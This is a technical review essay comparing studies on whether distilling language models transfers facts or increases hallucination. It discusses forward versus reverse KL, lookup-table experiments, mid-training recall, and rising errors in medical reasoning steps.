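Tang and Yang invented facts that no student could have seen before or could work out. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. A question names a table and gives two four-digit numbers, and the model looks up the four pairs of digits in turn. In one table, 1234 and 5678 give 9025. Because the digits are random, the rest of a table doesn't reveal a missing entry.

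The initial student learned 20 tables and how to work through a chain, in which each step uses the previous result. One teacher started as a copy of this student and learned five more tables. Another learned no new tables but practiced branching calculations, in which the model must return to an earlier result after working out a different one. Tang and Yang then trained fresh copies of the initial student under each teacher, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

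Across four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, the students learned the skill but few of the facts. On average, they solved 79.10% of branching problems whose structure was absent from all training, compared with 0.72% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach. They correctly answered 13.12% of questions on the new tables, compared with 0.03% for the other students. Given 32 attempts per question, they answered only 15.74% correctly at least once.

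Limited storage can't explain this, because each student was the same size as its teacher, and the teachers with the extra tables correctly answered all the single-step questions about those tables.

In one example of this failure, a student model working through a seven-step chain wrote each step in the right form, carried the results forward and ended with an answer, but it gave 0135 where the table has 8135.

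Changing the objective to forward KL restored much of the missing recall. The table shows the accuracy of two of the students on single-step questions about the new tables.

| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

The source of the text made almost no difference to recall under forward KL, so on-policy training itself isn't the obstacle. Tang and Yang's explanation, which matches the arithmetic above, is that reverse KL hardly penalizes a student for leaving out an answer to which it gives a negligible probability. This probably doesn't fully explain the results for their tables, which have only ten possible digits. If a student spreads its guesses evenly over the digits and the teacher gives the right one 99%, the push toward the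 right digit is about 0.89 under forward KL and 0.61 under reverse KL, a modest difference. The students also trained at a much lower learning rate than the teachers had, so longer training might have closed more of the gap.

Exact-match grading understates how much the students learned, because an answer counts only if all four digits match. If errors in the four digits are independent, the Qwen student with 10.95% of answers right has about 58% of single digits right, and the one with 54.10% has about 86%. The wrong answer 0135 has three correct digits. The grading method could therefore explain much of the apparent size of the failure, but not forward KL's better result, because both students were graded the same way.

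Tang and Yang also tested 809 real questions about facts that became public in 2026, after the student's pretraining data ended. They trained a teacher on the answers, and it got 84.55% right, almost 600 more questions than the student's initial 91. After distillation with reverse KL, the student got only 78 right. A different teacher raised the student's score on competition math from 35 to 48 of 201 problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact changes are uncertain, but the student clearly didn't learn the new facts. Tang and Yang don't report how they matched answers on the 2026 questions, though no plausible matching rule would miss several hundred correct answers. They didn't test forward KL on these questions.

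### The same teacher, early and late

He and colleagues studied ordinary facts and found that a teacher's effect depends on the stage of training. The student models had about 1 billion parameters and came from OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The teachers were instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

In the pre-training runs, the student started from random weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training runs, it started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and was trained on another 60 billion. (Mid-training is a later stage in which developers continue training on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text.) The researchers used the same mixture of text in both, so a difference between the stages can't be due to the mixture.

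Pre-training with a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and recall over ordinary next-token training. In mid-training, no setting of either divergence beat ordinary training on recall. The table shows average scores for mid-training with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, with distillation and ordinary training weighted equally. The recall scores cover TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

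| | Open-ended recall | Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 27.2 | 27.5 | 10.5 |
| No teacher | 30.3 | 41.3 | 26.1 |
| Forward KL | 29.0 | 47.0 | 36.1 |
| Reverse KL | 28.5 | 47.7 | 38.8 |

Distillation slowed the learning of facts but didn't reverse it. Recall rose by 3.1 points without a teacher, by 1.8 with forward KL and by 1.4 with reverse KL. On the multiple-choice tests, the distilled students did better than the one without a teacher, so an evaluator who used only those tests would have concluded that distillation improved the student's knowledge.

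The same student learned more facts from ordinary training, so limited storage can't explain the difference. The teacher didn't lack facts either, since its own recall score was about 41.5.

He and colleagues trace the slowdown to the teacher's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when a model gives one token all the probability and grows as the model spreads it more widely. They sorted the test questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training, a student trained without any teacher had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where it was least certain. The facts left to learn in mid-training are therefore mostly ones on which the teacher gives weak guidance.

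On such facts, distillation can work against the training text. If the student gives the right token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it only 0.10, ordinary training pushes the token up by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If forward KL has half the weight, the push is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = 0.25, because the teacher's lower probability pulls the student's down. For the least certain group, He and colleagues measured pushes of about half the ordinary strength. This is close to the opposite of copied overconfidence, since the student learns too little when the teacher gives the right token too low a probability.

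The figures of 67% and 5% come from a lenient test of learning, which checks only whether the student's top prediction matches the first token of an accepted answer. If a model writes years as two-digit tokens, a student about to write 1869 would pass the test for 1896. The true share of learned facts could be lower in every group, but the test's leniency is unlikely to explain the 62-point gap.

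He and colleagues propose Switch Distillation, which uses the teacher only where the teacher is confident. In each batch, the 20% of tokens with the lowest teacher entropy get reverse KL, and the rest get ordinary next-token training. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the reasoning score to 44.7 and the multiple-choice average to 49.3, while recall was 29.3, a point below training without a teacher. After the usual instruction and reinforcement training, recall was 28.2 for the Switch Distillation student and 27.5 for the student trained without a teacher. He and colleagues don't mark any of the recall differences at that stage as statistically significant, so the method appears to close the recall gap but not to improve on training without a teacher.

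The grader may have produced part of the slowdown. The teachers were instruction-tuned, and a student that picked up their wordier style could lose points on tests with short reference answers. After the later training, the student distilled with plain forward KL also scored within 0.1 points of the one trained without a teacher, as we would expect if the students had differed mainly in format. He and colleagues attribute the narrower gap partly to the undistilled student forgetting more. Their explanation has better support, because the losses were largest on the facts where the teacher was least certain, whereas a change of style should affect all facts more evenly. They saw the same general pattern, with more noise, in a 360-million-parameter student from another model family.

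### Training on answers the student doesn't know

Wee and Baghdadi (2024) test knowledge mismatch most directly in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*. They had two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answer TriviaQA questions. If a model's answer contained an accepted answer, they saved the accepted answer as the training reply. Otherwise they saved "I don't know". They fine-tuned the smaller model on each model's set separately.

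The larger model thus determined which questions got an answer, but the answers came from the key, which rules out copied falsehoods as a cause. The table shows results on 17,524 unseen questions after five passes through the training data, with hallucination rates calculated from the counts.

| Training set based on | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 | 3.9% |
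| The 13-billion-parameter model's knowledge | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 | 11.3% |

The student trained on the larger model's set gave an average of 125% more wrong answers when Wee and Baghdadi made the comparison after each of the five passes. The student also gave more correct answers every time.

In the table, this student attempted 1,569 more questions and got a little over half of them right (861 right, 708 wrong). On the net index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, it is slightly ahead, at 36.2 to 35.3. It also leads after the first two passes and trails after the third and fourth. Whether distillation did harm here depends on how heavily wrong answers count against the student.

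Wee and Baghdadi take the rise in wrong answers as confirmation of their hypothesis, but a simpler cause would produce the same pattern. The larger model could answer more questions, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and any student trained on that set would probably decline to answer less often. A stricter test would hold the share of "I don't know" examples constant and vary only whether the student could answer the remaining questions before training.

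The grader is unlikely to have caused the increase. Wee and Baghdadi acknowledge that the TriviaQA key is missing some correct answers, so a student that attempts more questions will have more correct answers marked wrong. But if the grader rejected 5% of correct answers for both students, those rejections would explain only about 45 of the 708 extra errors.

### Does the student copy the teacher's confidence?

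The evidence that students copy their teachers' overconfidence is weaker. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, but they were studying teachers they had deliberately made hard to learn from. They used reinforcement learning to keep each teacher accurate while moving its probabilities away from those of a small model. A company might do this to stop others from distilling its models.

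The students scored much lower after distillation. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, Gemma 3-4B fell from 68.9% to 27.6%, while its teacher still scored 79.1%. Zhan and colleagues then read prompts that the students had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterward, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find similar cases. On factual questions, they found fluent answers that contained false claims. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing and that distillation passed this habit on to the students.

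Students of ordinary teachers in the same study did not collapse, and Gemma 3-4B rose slightly, to between 70.5% and 70.8%, under three standard methods. The collapse is too large for a grading fault to explain fully, though some students also drifted into different answer labels, which could have lowered their scores. The study didn't measure how confident the students were or how often they declined to answer, and accuracy scores don't show whether students failed because they copied a habit of guessing or for some other reason. Reading only the losses also can't show how common the pattern is.

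Zhan and colleagues also had students write several solutions to the same question, then compared an ordinary teacher's scores for the correct and incorrect ones. On a hard multiple-choice knowledge test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher gave the incorrect solution the higher score in 59.7% of the comparisons for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On-policy distillation uses such scores as its training signal, so it could steer a student toward a wrong answer even when the teacher would answer correctly. Each score is a sum over all the tokens in a solution, so differences in length may explain some of these cases.

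A student can also become more certain than its teacher without copying anything. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions, each with one sampled teacher answer. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, as we would expect if the single answer did not reflect the teacher's uncertainty. In a second experiment with fixed training answers, however, the students' answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's.

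Cui and Pei report that student models hallucinated less when trained on several teacher answers per question. The average similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers rose from 0.319 to as much as 0.365. But the similarity score compares numerical representations of whole texts, and it could easily rate two sentences that differ only in a year as near-identical. The improvement could therefore come from closer wording, with no change in factual accuracy.

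### Better answers with worse reasoning

A multiple-choice score can rise while the text around the answer gets less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled medical reasoning from a DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher into Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning the student on two written solutions for each of 10,178 exam questions. On 1,273 test questions, the student's majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

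They also split one written solution per question into steps and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check each step for factual errors. The share of steps with an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3% after distillation. Averaged by question, the increase was 16.1 percentage points. In one case, both versions of the student picked the right option, but the distilled one confused an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate.

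Answer-only scoring doesn't detect this change. On the 784 questions where both versions reached the right option in the checked solution, the share of faulty steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Keeping only solutions with correct answers, a common way to select training data, would therefore leave many false claims in that data.

The student also improved largely by selecting better among options it already chose some of the time. Of the 159 questions it newly got right by majority vote, 123 had the right option as its second most frequent choice before distillation. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that distillation can improve the use of existing knowledge without adding much to it.

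The audit gives mixed evidence on overconfidence. The distilled student's confidence, judged by its votes, matched its accuracy better than before. But its solutions used about as much cautious wording as before while errors multiplied, so a reader would have no warning that individual claims had become less reliable.

A language model judged the steps for the main error figures, so those figures depend on how strict it was. Jiang and colleagues found an increase in errors with every judge and prompt they tried, ranging from 7.7 to 19.8 points. Two clinical experts, who labeled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, each found an increase of about 13 points. The judge may therefore have inflated the increase, but it can't account for all of it. Fewer, denser steps don't seem to explain the increase either. The distilled student wrote 7.0 steps per solution instead of 8.8,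 but the number of faulty steps per solution still rose from roughly 2.7 to 3.5.

About a quarter of the increase came from the 4.3% of training solutions for which the researchers had shown the teacher the right option and asked it to reason toward that answer. The effect was absent in some other settings. On a school science test, the share of faulty steps fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved on both measures in the medical test. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves many claims unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style.

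### When distillation reduced hallucination

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, report the opposite effect. They argue that ordinary training makes a model overconfident because it treats one next token as right and all others as wrong, and that learning from a teacher's probabilities reduces this overconfidence. They fine-tuned three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general instructions, with and without a larger teacher from the same family, and had them summarize news articles.

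This is a well-controlled comparison, but the gains are small. For Llama-2-7B on one set of articles, the share of summaries that a checking model classified as consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2%, with a spread of about 1.5 points between training runs. A second detector, which measures the student's attention to the article during generation, classified slightly less of the text as factual after distillation, 89.7% instead of 91.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, both measures improved by about two points on the same articles.

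Some or all of this result could be an artifact of the scoring methods. A checking model will probably rate a summary as more consistent if it copies more of the article's sentences, whether or not the student has become less prone to inventing details. The attention-based detector uses the student's internal activity, which training changes directly. The third measure, ROUGE-L, can easily miss a wrong date.

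*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The student models answered questions about a Samsung television using passages retrieved from its manual. Training on answers from stronger models such as GPT-4o reduced hallucination, but self-training reduced it by a comparable amount, so the improvement did not require a more knowledgeable teacher.

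Lewis and colleagues suspect that exposure bias, a student's lack of practice in continuing its own text, made distillation less effective. Knowledge mismatch may also have contributed, since a model's own answers are less likely than its teacher's to contain facts it hasn't learned. The main finding is a near tie, and noisy grading could hide a real difference between the two methods. A grader's preference for GPT-4o's style could also hide one by offsetting extra errors in the distilled student's answers.

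### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what the student had to do and in what they compared it with.

| Study | Task | Passage with the answer | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Short factual questions | No | Same training without a teacher | Recall improves in pre-training, slows in mid-training |
| Tang and Yang | Made-up and recent facts | No | Student before distillation, and forward with reverse KL | Little recall under reverse KL, much more under forward KL |
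| Wee and Baghdadi | Short factual questions | No | Training set fitted to the student's own knowledge | More right and more wrong answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Medical multiple choice with written reasoning | No | Student before distillation | Better answers, more false steps |
| Nguyen and colleagues | News summaries | Yes | Same training without a teacher | Slightly more consistent summaries on some measures |
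| Lewis and colleagues | Questions about a manual | Yes | Training on the model's own outputs | Similar reductions in hallucination |

The results differ most clearly by whether the student was given a passage containing the answer. A student that can read the answer doesn't need to have stored it, so distillation can help by teaching it to stay close to the text. The experiments with lookup tables and competition math suggest that skills like this transfer more easily than facts. The same student could make fewer mistakes about a television manual it is given and still get the year of Racim's birth wrong. No study in the table tested one distilled student both with and without the passage, which would be the most direct way to check this explanation.

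Differences in the teachers and the training text explain why the forward KL objective restored most of the recall in the lookup-table experiments but slowed recall in mid-training. The lookup-table teachers had learned the new facts perfectly, so they could give strong guidance on exactly what the student lacked. The OLMo-2 teachers made uncertain predictions about many of the remaining facts, while the students without a teacher learned from text that stated those facts directly. Forward KL can pass on facts that a teacher has learned well, but the original text is a better source for facts that the teacher has only partly learned.

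The graders also measured different things. A consistency checker tests whether the article supports a summary, a multiple-choice key checks only the chosen option, and a short-answer key checks whether the student produced the fact. The medical student model improved by one of these standards while its explanations got worse, and the OLMo-2 students gained on multiple-choice knowledge while falling behind on open-ended recall. Tests of open-ended recall are the most relevant evidence on invented numbers and garbled names in closed-book answers, and their results are the least favorable to distillation.
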